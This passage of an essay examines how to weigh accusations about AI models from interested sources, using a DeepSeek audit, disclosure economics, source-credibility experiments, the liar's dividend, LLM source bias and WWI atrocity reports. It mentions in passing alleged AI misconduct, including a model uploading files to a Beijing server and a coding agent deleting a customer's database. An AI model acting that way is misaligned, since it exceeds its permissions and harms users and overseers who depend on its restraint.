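Ignoring everything that an interested source has selected would also be a mistake. Yudkowsky warns that "that argument was filtered" can become an excuse for dismissing any unwelcome evidence. Someone who already knows the best evidence for their own side has no reason to suppose that more of it is hidden, and has to accept that the other side's facts count. Selected evidence is more likely to mislead someone who is new to a dispute and has heard only one side.

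### The missing comparison in an audit of DeepSeek

An audit from January 2025, now of historical interest, shows how much a comparison can matter. NewsGuard, which sells reliability ratings for online information, tested DeepSeek's new chatbot on ten false news stories, using three styles of prompt. Wang, Lin and Sadeghi (2025), in *DeepSeek Debuts with 83 Percent ‘Fail Rate’*, reported that it repeated the false claim 30 per cent of the time and gave a non-answer 53 per cent of the time, for a total fail rate of 83 per cent. Ten competing chatbots averaged 62 per cent on the same prompts. NewsGuard published their scores without saying which chatbot got which.

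In one prompt, NewsGuard asked DeepSeek whether a leading Syrian chemist had been assassinated at his home in Damascus. There is no evidence that this chemist exists. DeepSeek replied that China does not interfere in Syria's internal affairs and hopes for peace there. NewsGuard's full report discussed this answer under the heading "A Mouthpiece for China". Gizmodo's *The Knives Are Coming Out for DeepSeek AI* reports that when the outlet gave ChatGPT the same prompt, ChatGPT replied that the chemist had been assassinated and that people widely attributed the killing to factions in the civil war.

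DeepSeek evaded a question that ChatGPT, a leading American product, got wrong. A reader who saw only DeepSeek's answer might conclude that a Chinese product had failed where a Western one would have succeeded. NewsGuard's full report mentions that nine of the ten competitors had repeated the story, but the headline figure does not show this.

NewsGuard also criticised DeepSeek for giving the Chinese government's position on three of the ten stories although the prompts had nothing to do with China, and ChatGPT's mistake about a chemist does not excuse that. A day later, Wang, Sadeghi and Lin (2025) reported in *Chinese Chatbot Phenom is a Disinformation Machine* that DeepSeek had advanced Beijing's position in 60 per cent of its answers to prompts about Chinese, Russian and Iranian false claims.

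Other details in the full report also affect what the fail rate means. Eight of DeepSeek's nine false answers came when the tester posed as someone trying to spread a falsehood, for example by asking for an article with an inflated figure for Russian missile production. Some of DeepSeek's non-answers may reflect old training data, because its responses repeatedly gave October 2023 as the cutoff for its information and several prompts concerned events of December 2024.

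NewsGuard's general manager, Matt Skibinski, told Gizmodo that the report was meant to show an industry-wide problem. He pointed to two earlier audits that had named ChatGPT-4 and found misinformation in 98 and 100 per cent of its responses. NewsGuard's stated policy was to name new chatbots at launch and then include them anonymously in its monthly audits. This is a good answer to any suspicion that NewsGuard was protecting American companies, but readers could not learn from the earlier audits how ChatGPT did on the prompts that DeepSeek failed.

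Gizmodo's evidence was selective too. Another tester, Promptfoo, had found that DeepSeek censored its answers to 85 per cent of 1,360 prompts on topics sensitive to the Chinese government. Gizmodo responded with a few adapted prompts that ChatGPT also refused. These show that ChatGPT sometimes refuses such requests, but its overall refusal rate might still be far below 85 per cent. Promptfoo said it was working on a similarly extensive test of ChatGPT, which would be the right way to measure that rate.

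### Claims that readers cannot check

In economists' models, how much a listener can learn from an informed speaker with a known interest depends on whether anyone can check what the speaker says. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models the case where nobody can. A sender who knows the facts passes a message to a receiver, whose decision then affects them both. Economists call this cheap talk because the sender faces no penalty for any message, true or false.

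For example, suppose a rival knows how severe a fault is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely beforehand. A regulator wants restrictions exactly as strict as the fault is severe, while the rival wants them 10 points stricter. If the regulator took the rival's numbers at face value, the rival would report a fault of 40 as 50. If the regulator always subtracted 10, the rival would add 20 to the true figure, so the regulator can't believe any exact figure the rival reports.

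A vague statement can be credible. Suppose the rival says "mild" for any fault below 30 and "serious" for any above, and the regulator responds with the midpoints, 15 and 65. For a fault of exactly 30, the rival would like restrictions of 40, which is equally far from both responses. It prefers the response to "mild" for milder faults and the response to "serious" for worse ones, so it has no reason to lie. If the rival wanted restrictions only 2 points stricter than the regulator did, it could credibly use as many as five grades. If it wanted them 25 or more points stricter, even two grades would not be credible, and the regulator would learn nothing.

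In Crawford and Sobel's general result, the sender also in effect reports only which range the truth lies in. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains that the sender can reveal everything when sender and receiver want the same thing, but that messages are no more useful than babbling when one's gain is exactly the other's loss.

A company's announcement that a competitor's model is dangerous, with no trace or prompt attached, is close to cheap talk. The reader may reasonably give the broad claim some credence and disregard the precise degree of danger. But the cheap-talk model assumes that the receiver knows exactly how far the sender's wishes differ from their own, and readers seldom know how much a company would gain from an accusation. It also assumes that lying carries no penalty, which is too pessimistic about a company that might be found out. *Strategic Communication with Lying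 Costs* describes lying without penalty and being unable to lie as the two extremes of a continuum, and most AI companies are probably somewhere between them.

### Silence about facts that others can check

At the other extreme, a seller can withhold facts but cannot lie about them. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. Buyers know the seller has counted the apples, and they can check any label for free. If a label reads "at least six", they should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, they should assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number.

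The same thing could happen among AI developers. Suppose five of them know that their models fail a safety test 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 per cent of the time. If they all stay silent, customers assume the average of 3 per cent, so the best two gain by publishing. The average for the other three is then 4 per cent, which gives the third a reason to publish. The fourth then publishes too, and everyone can work out the fifth's result from its silence. Grossman's more surprising finding is that the argument also applies to a seller with no competitors.

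Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gets the same result for a salesman with many pieces of data, as long as the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding some. If the buyer can take in only a few pieces, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no more favourable than the weakest one reported. An accuser who publishes the three worst transcripts from thousands of runs is like this salesman, except that the accuser's favourable data are the damaging transcripts. A reader should assume that the unpublished runs are no more damaging than the mildest of the three.

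These arguments hold only if buyers know what information the seller has, and people outside an AI company often don't know which tests it ran. Suppose half of all models have a fault, and developers publish when a perfectly accurate test finds nothing and stay silent otherwise. If every developer ran the test, silence would prove the fault. If only 40 per cent ran it, silence raises the probability of a fault only from 50 to 62.5 per cent, because most silent developers never ran the test.

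It is also doubtful that claims are always easy to check and evidence always easy to disclose. Confirming a behaviour that appears once in 100,000 calls takes many calls, and traces may be risky to release because they contain customers' data or instructions for an attack. A source's silence is the strongest evidence against it when readers know that it has the information and could release it easily and safely.

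### Companies' scores when others can check them

Grossman's sellers are honest because lying about the number of apples is pointless. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has some evidence on whether AI companies behave similarly. It compared developers' published scores on GPQA diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with scores from its own runs for eight models, each from a different company. The models were released between 2023 and 2025 and included OpenAI's GPT-5, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. None of the published scores differed significantly from Epoch's.

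Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used one from a third party that Mistral had endorsed. Six of the seven real self-reports were 0.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher than Epoch's results, and DeepSeek's was 0.2 points lower. The average excess was 1.1 points, which could easily be chance. The comparison is good evidence against large exaggeration but only weak evidence against small exaggeration, because Epoch's measurements had standard errors of 2 to 3 points. A company could have added 3 points to its score without Epoch noticing.

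Epoch notes that it tested only one model per company on one benchmark, and that it would have missed any systematic bias in its own method. The comparison also did not test claims about misconduct. A score on a well-known set of questions is among the easiest claims about a model to check, while a report of rare behaviour in a company's internal tests is much harder to verify. And the companies were describing their own products, so their accuracy may not carry over to accusations against competitors.

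The comparison also could not detect selective reporting. A company can report an accurate score on GPQA diamond and omit a benchmark on which it did badly. Meta's published score for Llama 4 Maverick was close to Epoch's. But the complaint by Hooker and her co-authors about Meta's private leaderboard tests concerned which results the public saw, and all of those results could have been accurate.

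### When opponents bring out the truth

If one side leaves out whatever hurts its case, the other side may supply it. Courts rely on this. Their theory, as Yudkowsky puts it, is that two biased people are easier to find than one unbiased person. He thinks that two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when a question has only two possible answers, but that many real questions have more. If an accuser argues that a model was spying and the model's developer argues that the test was faulty, neither has much reason to check whether the behavior was a habit left over from training.

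*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when competition between such parties reveals everything relevant, assuming they provide only verifiable information. A shrewd decision-maker who knows what information exists and what each party wants may not need competition, because she can interpret silence the way Grossman's buyers do. Competition is not generally enough for a naive or poorly informed decision-maker, but it can partly or wholly make up for what she lacks if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

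*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) states the condition in a form that is easier to apply. The truth comes out if, whatever it is, some party wants it known. This seems to hold when a single model is accused, because its developer wants people to know if it is sound and competitors want them to know if it is faulty. But if every company's model has the same fault, perhaps because they all trained on similar data, no company wants that known. Gentzkow and Kamenica also point out that parties who can respond to one another may all keep quiet, each fearing that a first disclosure would lead the others to disclose more. Two AI companies that know of faults in each other's models could both keep quiet for this reason, and a reader would then need evidence from outside the industry.

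Opposing sources bring out the truth only if the party that wants it known can also prove it. Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example with two drug companies that can each publish results only about their own drug. Each drug has a 20 per cent chance of working well for a given customer. Half the customers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug will probably work well for them. If neither company publishes, each sells to 25 per cent of customers. If only one publishes, it sells to 20 per cent and its competitor sells to 40 per cent. If both publish, each sells to 34 per cent. Both would sell more if both published than if neither did, but each sells more by staying silent whatever the other does. If they could publish results about each other's drugs, full disclosure would be a stable outcome.

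AI models that anyone can use resemble the second version of this example, because competitors can test them, as OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's. The first version is closer to the case of an unreleased model or the internal logs of a closed one. A customer who says that a coding agent deleted his database has every reason to want the truth known, but the developer may hold the only complete record, in which case competitors cannot supply the missing evidence. The developer's silence may still be informative if everyone knows that the logs exist and the customer has agreed to their release.

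Adding sources does not always help. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that when publishing verifiable evidence is burdensome, each source may disclose less if it expects others to disclose more, and an additional source can leave the audience worse off. For example, five companies that could each spend a month testing a suspicious model may all wait for another to do it.

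### Questions for an interested source

English courts once refused to hear witnesses who stood to gain from the outcome of a case, for fear that they would lie. Jeremy Bentham attacked such exclusions in his *Rationale of Judicial Evidence* (1827), arguing that courts should hear witnesses with an interest but weigh their testimony with caution. The Evidence Act 1843 allowed these witnesses to testify but still excluded the parties themselves, and the Evidence Act 1851 let the parties testify in most civil cases. The other side could then cross-examine them, and the jury could decide how much to believe.

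Journalists, customers and regulators who publicly question the source of a report about a model should start by asking how many tests the source ran. The count should include abandoned prompts and settings, and any other models tested, because a company that examines eight competitors and writes about the worst one has had eight chances of a false alarm. The answer is more convincing if the source listed its tests in writing before running them.

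The source should also say what else it found, including the runs in which the model behaved well and whatever came before the damaging part of the trace. The accused developer is worth asking too, because it has the opposite reason to be selective and may know of similar complaints from its own customers.

Unlike a neutral tester, a rival company has its own model, and it should also report how that model did on the same test. If the rival's model passed, the fault may be specific to the accused model. If both failed equally often, either the fault is common or the test is bad, and customers would gain little by switching to the rival. A refusal to report the result is hard to excuse, because the rival has already built the test and could run it on its own model with little extra work.

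## How people respond to the source of a claim

Readers can use Bayes' rule to work out how much they can reasonably discount a claim because of its source, but few do so before they react to a name. Psychologists have studied these reactions mainly by showing people the same text under different names. If the researchers assign the names at random, a consistent difference in responses must come from the name.

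### The same article from Oppenheimer and from *Pravda*

In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave history students at Yale booklets of four short articles, on the sale of antihistamines without a prescription, the feasibility of an atomic submarine, the causes of a steel shortage and the future of cinemas. Each article ended with the name of its supposed author or publisher. In every booklet, the experimenters expected students to trust two of these names and distrust the other two. An article arguing that nobody could yet build a practicable atomic submarine carried the name of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in some booklets and that of the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* in others. Each article also had a version with the opposite conclusion, so neither source always took the same side.

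The students had rated the sources five days before reading the articles, in what looked like an unrelated opinion survey. About 94 per cent of them considered Oppenheimer trustworthy, and 1 per cent considered *Pravda* trustworthy. The survey also asked for their opinions on the four topics, which they gave again straight after reading and four weeks later. Only 61 students were present all three times, which left 122 readings of articles from trusted sources and 122 from distrusted ones.

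Immediately after reading, a net 23 per cent of opinions had moved towards the article's conclusion when the source was trusted, and 6.6 per cent when it was distrusted, after subtracting students who moved the other way. The gap was widest for the submarine, where Oppenheimer's name produced a net change of 36 per cent and *Pravda*'s produced none. On the future of cinemas, a gossip columnist whom few students trusted produced a slightly larger net change than *Fortune* magazine. The results for single topics are rough because each figure is based on about 30 readings, but the effect of a distrusted source probably does vary with the subject.

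The students answered 82 per cent of factual questions correctly after reading the distrusted articles and 84 per cent after reading the trusted ones, a difference well within chance. They learned what they read in *Pravda* but did not believe its conclusion. When a distrusted company publishes a detailed accusation against a competitor, readers may likewise remember the details without being convinced.

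The name at the end of the article also affected how students judged its quality. Among students who had disagreed with the article's position or had no opinion, 50 per cent thought the facts justified the conclusion when the author was trusted, and 37 per cent thought so when the same article came from a distrusted author. Among students who had already agreed, 72 per cent and 51 per cent thought so. A student's prior opinion therefore made about as much difference as the author's name.

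These figures don't show how much a distrusted source reduces belief, because Hovland and Weiss had no neutral source for comparison. Some of the gap may come from added trust in Oppenheimer rather than distrust of *Pravda*. Hovland and Weiss attributed most of the gap to rejection of the distrusted sources, but wrote that only an experiment with a neutral baseline could settle the point.

### How the discount wears off

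Four weeks later the gap had closed. The net change produced by trusted sources had fallen from 23 to about 12 per cent, and the change produced by distrusted sources had risen from 6.6 to 14. For the *Pravda* article, the net change had risen from zero to about 14 per cent. Psychologists call this pattern the sleeper effect.

The students' ratings of the sources hardly changed, so they had not come to think better of *Pravda*. Hovland and Weiss thought that the students had stopped connecting the article's content with its source. A student asked about submarines a month later would recall the arguments and the conclusion without thinking of the newspaper that printed them. Many students had also forgotten the sources' names. Among those who had disagreed with a distrusted source, 93 per cent could name it straight after reading, but only 55 per cent could four weeks later. Those who had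 agreed with a distrusted source remembered it better, at 77 per cent.

Hovland and Weiss showed that the fall in agreement with trusted sources and the rise in agreement with distrusted ones differed by more than chance would explain, but they reported no separate test of the rise, so the evidence for it is weaker. Later researchers therefore distinguish a relative sleeper effect, in which the gap between sources closes, from an absolute one, in which people come to believe the distrusted message more. Early reports typically established only the relative effect, which can occur simply because people forget what the trusted source told them. If the effect is absolute, a false accusation from a distrusted source gains believers over time even if nobody repeats it, whereas a relative effect means only that a careful tester's report loses its advantage over a rumour.

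Hovland and Weiss chose sources that could plausibly have argued either side. They thought the discount might last if a source and its position were so closely linked that nobody could think of one without the other. Readers may well remember who made an accusation if the accuser is famous for making it. But press coverage often separates the accusation from the accuser on the first day. One headline about the attempted upload to Beijing began with the words "Cohere says", but the headlines in CNA and IBTimes UK mentioned only Alibaba's model, so someone who skimmed those two would not learn who made the accusation.

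The order in which readers learn things may also matter. According to *The continued influence effect and situation models*, readers build a mental picture of an event as they take in a report. If they already know how credible the source is, that knowledge shapes the picture. If they find out afterwards, they store it separately, and its connection to the picture weakens over time. The paper predicted that, in its experiment, 45 minutes of sums and reading would be enough for the connection to stop affecting people's judgements. If this account is right, a journalist should name an interested source in the first sentence instead of the last paragraph.

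*Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* reports that warnings on fake news help only briefly and that partisan bias returns with time. A person may also see the story again without the warning, on another platform or in a message from a friend. A label such as "claim by a competitor" would probably need to appear on every copy of an accusation to do much good. A reader who wants to remember to discount a claim should write its source next to it.

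Readers depend more on what they are told about some subjects than others. *Questioning More* (Carter and Carter, 2021), a study of the Russian state broadcaster RT, argues that propaganda aimed at foreigners influences their beliefs about foreign affairs more than their beliefs about conditions in their own country. One plausible reason is that people can compare claims about their own country with what they see every day. Someone who uses a chatbot at work can likewise check a claim that it lies constantly, but has no such experience to help them judge a claim about rare behaviour in a foreign company's security test.

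### Proposals from an adversary

Reactive devaluation means rating a proposal or claim lower because an adversary made it. Research on it began with negotiations, where it can stop two sides from accepting terms that would suit both. Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) studied it with real peace plans in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*. In their first study, Israeli Jews who believed that an Israeli-written plan came from the Palestinians liked it less than those who believed it came from their own government. In the second, both Jewish and Arab citizens of Israel thought less of a Palestinian plan when the researchers attributed it to the other side.

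People may distrust a source even when it comes from their own country. The second study also included a proposal attributed to an Israeli government that favoured compromise. Arab participants considered it relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries. So did Jewish "hawks", who disagreed with that government, but Jewish "doves" did not. Similarly, a reader in San Francisco could distrust an accusation from an American AI company as strongly as one from Beijing if they think the company exaggerates dangers to win regulation.

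In a third study, Maoz and colleagues looked at how participants understood the terms of a proposal, since the same words can mean different things coming from different people. For example, people might take a "gradual" withdrawal to mean a few months if a friendly government proposes it, but never if a hostile one does. Reports of model misconduct contain many such words. If a competitor writes that a model "attempted to exfiltrate data", a sceptic may read this as an exaggerated description of a routine backup, while a reader who trusts the competitor may imagine stolen customer records. Quoting the command the model ran and the instructions it was given leaves both readers less to guess.

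Experiments on proposals apply only partly to accusations. In a negotiation, an adversary's offer is partly a sign of what the adversary wants, which can be a good reason to like it less. But whether a model deleted a log does not depend on whether an adversary benefits. Reactive devaluation of an accusation is therefore harder to justify once the reader has the record, though an adversary's interest still affects how likely the adversary is to have forged or selected the record.

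### When the accused calls the evidence fake

The accused is also a source, and it can claim that the evidence against it is fabricated. Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a guilty party gets from this claim when people know that convincing fakes exist.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, measured how much support politicians gain by calling a true story false. They ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022, using real scandals in which four former politicians, two from each main party, had made offensive remarks. Each participant read a report of one scandal, though in two of the experiments some watched a video of it instead. Some then saw no reply from the politician, while others saw an invented reply that called the story false and either stressed how hard it is to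 know what is true these days or blamed the politician's opponents. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

When the scandal was reported in text, both of the politician's replies raised support. Across four experiments, support was 0.17 standard deviations higher after the reply that stressed uncertainty than after no reply, and 0.21 higher after the reply that blamed opponents. In the first experiment, about 44 per cent of people who saw no reply disagreed that they would support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who saw either reply. Blaming opponents raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among people from the politician's own party and by 0.17 among people from the opposing party.

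Both replies worked less well against video. Two experiments tested them, and in three of the four comparisons the politician gained nothing measurable. In the fourth, from November 2022, blaming opponents produced a gain of 0.14 standard deviations. Schiff and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for this gain, including a recent election and wider awareness of deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings made with AI. They also point out that the lies differed slightly between formats, since the politician had to allege that a video was a deepfake but could simply call a text story untrue.

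A smaller experiment from early 2024 casts doubt on how long video will remain resistant to false claims that it is fake. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in a German-language online study a genuine video of one of two American state politicians slurring words in a speech. Participants imagined finding it on social media with a claim that the speaker was drunk. They then read a statement in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake. On a scale from 1 to 7, ratings of leadership ability averaged 3.0 for both politicians after the apology, and 4.4 and 4.1 after the deepfake claim.

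This difference is large, but Grohmann and colleagues had no group in which the politician stayed silent. An apology for being drunk at work admits the offence, so it may have lowered the ratings more than the lie raised them. Their analysis of how the effect came about fits this explanation, because only about a sixth of the effect came from a stronger belief that someone had manipulated the video. The lie raised that belief by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale for one politician and 0.8 for the other. But for the first politician, the average was close to "undecided" even among people who had read an apology that accepted the video as real. Many participants seem to have had doubts about the footage that the apology did not remove.

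Calling the evidence fake worked best in these experiments when the evidence was text, and a model's trace is usually text. A log is also easier to make up than a video, and most readers don't know what a real one looks like. An accused developer that says "anyone could have typed this" may therefore persuade many people, whether or not it is true. But the participants were judging politicians, to whom many voters feel some loyalty, and none had to weigh one AI company's accusation against another's denial. The same reply may help a company more or less than it helped the politicians.

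The wording of a denial may not matter much. In their third experiment, with 2,996 people, Schiff and colleagues compared a claim of misinformation with a plain denial and with an apology. The claim of misinformation brought 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology, but it did not do significantly better than the plain denial. An accused company would therefore probably gain little by claiming that logs were forged instead of simply denying the accusation.

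In the same experiment, belief in the scandal was 0.33 standard deviations lower when the politician called the story misinformation than when he apologized. In three other experiments with a similar measure of belief, the same kind of claim made no significant difference compared with silence. So most of that 0.33 difference probably comes from people becoming surer of the story once the politician had confirmed it. They were right to become surer, since the admission was against his interest. Admitting the remark also lost him support, which helps to explain why admissions are rare.

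An outside check may remove the liar's gain. In the second experiment, a reply that stressed uncertainty raised support by 0.08 standard deviations, but the gain nearly disappeared when a fact-check rejecting the reply followed. This is only modest support for fact-checking, because the original gain was barely distinguishable from zero. For an accusation against an open-weight model, the equivalent of a fact-check would be another tester running the published prompt and reporting the result.

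### Bias or reasonable updating

The name of a source is itself evidence, so people who judge a claim differently when the name changes are not necessarily biased. A student in 1951 who thought that *Pravda* would have printed the article whether or not it was true was right to learn nothing from it. An Israeli participant who believed the researchers' false claim that Palestinians had written a peace plan could reasonably infer that the Palestinians saw advantages for their own side in its vaguer clauses.

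The liar's dividend may be partly reasonable too. The last experiment by Schiff and colleagues asked 2,838 people directly whether the politician had made the remark. Of those who saw no reply, 44 per cent believed he had, compared with 36 per cent of those who saw the reply about uncertainty and 35 per cent of those who saw the one about opponents. If the first two figures were one reader's probabilities before and after the denial, they would imply a likelihood ratio of about 0.7, which happens to match the ratio for a developer's denial in the earlier invented example. A group's percentages are not one person's probabilities, but a careful reader with no bias in the politician's favour could lower their estimate by about this much.

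Experiments that vary only the source's name cannot separate the two explanations, because people who dislike a source usually also think it is unreliable. A better design measures what each participant already believes about the source, uses those beliefs to calculate how much the claim should change that person's view, and compares this with how much it does. Harris and colleagues did something close to this in their experiments on expert opinion, where people's ratings broadly fitted the calculation. This design can detect people who depart from their own assumptions, but not people whose assumptions come from dislike, such as a reader who believes that a foreign laboratory always lies because it is foreign.

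An experimenter can account for such readers by supplying the source's record. For example, the experimenter could give all participants the same figures for the biased rival in the earlier example, whose accusation should raise the probability of a fault from 5 per cent to 19. Half the participants would be told that the tester is from their own country, and half that it is from a rival one. If the first group's average estimate is 19 per cent and the second's is 8, the record doesn't explain the difference. The second group might still doubt the record's accuracy, so the experimenter should also ask about that or let participants watch the record build up over many cases.

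A third approach is to ask a question whose answer depends little or not at all on the source. Hovland and Weiss came close when they asked whether the facts in an article justified its conclusion. The 13-point gap among students who had not agreed beforehand looks more like bias than the change in opinion does, although some students may have doubted the facts themselves. A stricter test for model misconduct would have all participants first accept that a log is genuine, then say whether it shows the model running a command that its instructions forbade. The name of the company that supplied the log should not affect their answers.

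The sleeper effect is hard to defend as reasonable updating, because the students learned nothing in those four weeks that made *Pravda* a better authority on submarines, and they did not rate it as one. The effect is a failure of memory and does not look like prejudice, since it helped the distrusted source.

People can be right to discount a rival's accusation and still discount it too much or too little. Asking whether they had a reason to be suspicious won't reveal this error. It is more useful to write down how often they expect the accuser's reports to be false, and then the rate they would expect from a friendly company with the same stake and record. If the two rates differ, they should be able to name the evidence for the difference. This works best before they read the accusation, because an unwelcome conclusion can make almost any source look less reliable.

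### Language models as readers

A trace can run to thousands of lines, so many people will ask a language model to read one for them, and the model may respond to names differently than a person would. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) tested four models: OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and a model from the French company Mistral. Each model wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 contested topics, such as lockdowns, media freedom and the war in Ukraine, for a total of 4,800. All four then rated their agreement with every statement under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. In one condition, the statement had no author. In the others, the prompt attributed it to a person, to a person from China, France or the United States, or to an AI model, named or unnamed.

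When no author was named, the models' average agreement was above 90 per cent for statements from each of the four. Attributing the same statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. Across all topics, the largest drop was 6.2 per cent, for DeepSeek Reasoner, the Chinese model. On international relations, its agreement fell by about 24 per cent and Grok 2's by 14. The drop for o3-mini was below 3 per cent, and Mistral's was too uncertain to count as an effect.

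Some individual ratings changed much more. DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement with a statement in favour of Taiwan's sovereignty fell from 85 per cent to 0 when the statement was attributed to "a person from China" instead of "a person". The same change in attribution reduced its agreement with a defence of press freedom from 95 to 20 per cent. Grok 2's agreement with a case for universal public healthcare also fell, from 95 per cent to 0, when the case was attributed to an American instead of an unspecified person.

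In the explanations they wrote for these ratings, DeepSeek Reasoner rejected the statement on Taiwan because a Chinese person should be expected to follow Beijing's position, and Grok 2 objected that public healthcare did not match the American system. Germani and Spitale think the models judged each statement against the view expected from the author's country, rather than expressing hostility to foreigners. They add that developers may also have trained models, deliberately or not, to follow official positions on sensitive subjects.

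Either way, the models misused the author's identity. A statement that goes against what its author's government wants is, if anything, more likely to be sincere, for the same reason that an admission is stronger evidence than a denial. But the models counted the conflict against the statement. A model that reasoned this way about misconduct might discount a Chinese engineer's report of a fault in a Chinese model, when the report would deserve extra weight.

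Statements about the environment showed no visible penalty for Chinese authors, and on the war in Gaza, DeepSeek Reasoner and Mistral agreed slightly more with Chinese authors and slightly less with American ones. The models already rated most statements highly when no author was given, so naming one could lower agreement far more than raise it. Agreeing with an opinion is also a different task from deciding whether a log is genuine or what it shows, so the percentages cannot be used to estimate how much a model would discount a technical report.

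All four models are also well behind those of late 2026, and newer ones may respond less to an author's nationality, or differently. Anyone who relies on a model to read a trace can test the particular model. The simplest way is to run the same question several times with the accuser and the accused named, and several times with neutral labels such as "Company A". If the verdicts differ by more than they do between repeated runs of the same prompt, the names are affecting the answer. (Models also tend to favour their own outputs when they act as graders, which is a reason to try more than one.)

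Removing names takes care when they are part of the evidence. In Cohere's traces, the model uploaded the file to a storage server in Beijing, so deleting the address would delete part of what the model did. The reader could instead replace it throughout with the address of an American company's server in Virginia and change the developer's name to match. Both versions should lead to the same conclusion about whether the model had permission to upload the file. If the reading model finds a forbidden upload in the Beijing version and a harmless backup in the Virginia one, its verdict cannot be relied on until a person has gone through the log.

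## How exposed falsehoods made later true reports harder to believe

People who find out that one story was false may doubt similar stories, including true ones from other sources. The best-known case began in August 1914, when Germany invaded Belgium and its soldiers killed thousands of civilians. Allied newspapers and officials mixed reports of those killings with invented stories. When the inventions were exposed in the 1920s, many people stopped believing in the killings too. During the Second World War, some officials and editors cited the earlier inventions as a reason for doubting reports that Germany was murdering the Jews.

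### Belgium in 1914 and the Bryce Report

In December 1914 the British government appointed a committee to assess the evidence about the German army's conduct. Its chairman was James Bryce, a historian and former ambassador to Washington. The Bryce Report appeared on 12 May 1915, five days after a German submarine sank the passenger ship *Lusitania*. According to Neander's *The German Corpse Factory* (2013), Britain's War Propaganda Bureau distributed the report in thirty languages and sent 41,000 copies to the United States, which Britain hoped to bring into the war. The committee was therefore working for a government that had an interest in its findings.

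The Western Front Association's *The Truth About German Atrocities* (2008) gives the committee's four conclusions in full. The committee considered it proved that German troops had carried out "deliberate and systematically organised massacres" in many parts of Belgium, and had murdered civilians and raped women. It also found that officers had ordered looting and arson as part of a system of terror prepared before the war began, and that soldiers had used civilians as shields.

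The Committee on Alleged German Outrages (1915) described its method in some detail. It read more than 1,200 statements, most of them by Belgian refugees. Lawyers had questioned the witnesses and noted which ones they distrusted, but had no power to put anyone on oath. The committee rejected most hearsay, though it kept some that confirmed or explained other evidence. It had good reason to withhold the witnesses' names, since many had relatives in occupied Belgium, but this meant that readers could not find and question them. According to Neander, the committee itself examined no eyewitnesses.

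Witnesses from different towns, who had not spoken to one another, described the same kinds of event, and this convinced the committee. Such agreement is strong evidence if each witness is describing what he saw, but much weaker if some of them are repeating a rumour, since the same rumour can reach many towns. The committee also had diaries taken from dead German soldiers, which it considered in one respect its weightiest evidence because they came from "a hostile source". This reasoning was sound, because a soldier who writes in his own diary that his unit shot villagers has no motive to help the British.

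John Horne and Alan Kramer, historians at Trinity College Dublin, re-examined the subject in *German Atrocities, 1914* (2001). According to Publishers Weekly, they put the number of French and Belgian civilians killed between August and November at over 6,500. Kramer's later article *Atrocities*, in 1914-1918-online, gives 5,521 deliberate killings in Belgium and 906 in France from August to October. In 129 incidents, the German army killed ten or more people. At Dinant, a town on the river Meuse, it killed 674, a tenth of the population. In one suburb, German soldiers were guarding a group of inhabitants when French troops opened fire from across the river. A furious battalion commander ordered his men to kill the captives, who could not have fired the shots. Seventy-seven people died, most of them women and children.

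The German government said its soldiers had executed civilians for illegally taking part in the fighting. Kramer finds that there was virtually no shooting by civilians. German soldiers had learned in training to expect civilians to shoot at them, so when hidden French or Belgian troops fired on them, they blamed the nearest villagers.

Kramer writes that most official Allied reports were right about the nature and rough extent of the violence. The Bryce Report therefore holds up well on the killings, the burning and the use of human shields. Its claim that the terror was planned in advance fits less well with Kramer's account, in which many massacres began with panic and a false belief about who was shooting. There were many accounts of rape, but Kramer says its frequency is hard to assess and there is no sign it was army policy. Some of the most famous stories of the war were invented,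 including those of German soldiers cutting off Belgian children's hands and crucifying a Canadian soldier.

According to an essay at History News Network, the American lawyer Clarence Darrow tested the story of the severed hands in 1915 by offering 1,000 dollars to anyone who could produce a Belgian or French boy with such an injury, and nobody claimed the money. This was a fair test of that story, but it gave no evidence about whether soldiers had shot 674 people at Dinant.

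The committee had promised that the Home Department would keep the original statements, with the names, for reference after the war. They have never come to light, according to History Ireland's *James Bryce and the politics of inhumanity* (2015). The polemical essay at History News Network claims that their disappearance led most historians to dismiss 99 per cent of the atrocities in the report. That figure is presumably rhetorical, but without the originals nobody could sort the reliable statements from the unreliable ones, and readers who had caught the British in other lies had little reason to give the statements the benefit of the doubt.

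### The corpse factory

In April 1917 British newspapers reported that the Germans were boiling down the bodies of their own dead soldiers to make soap, lubricants, fertiliser and pig food. Neander traces the story to rumours in occupied Belgium, in France and in the Allied trenches. In the second half of March, the Belgian exile press described a factory in Germany that did this. *The Times* and the *Daily Mail* then combined the Belgian story with a German war correspondent's mention of a plant for processing *Kadaver*. The word means animal carcasses, but the newspapers translated it as "corpses", and Neander thinks they did so deliberately. Reuters, whose general manager was also running the news division of the British government's Department of Information, cabled the story around the world the same day.

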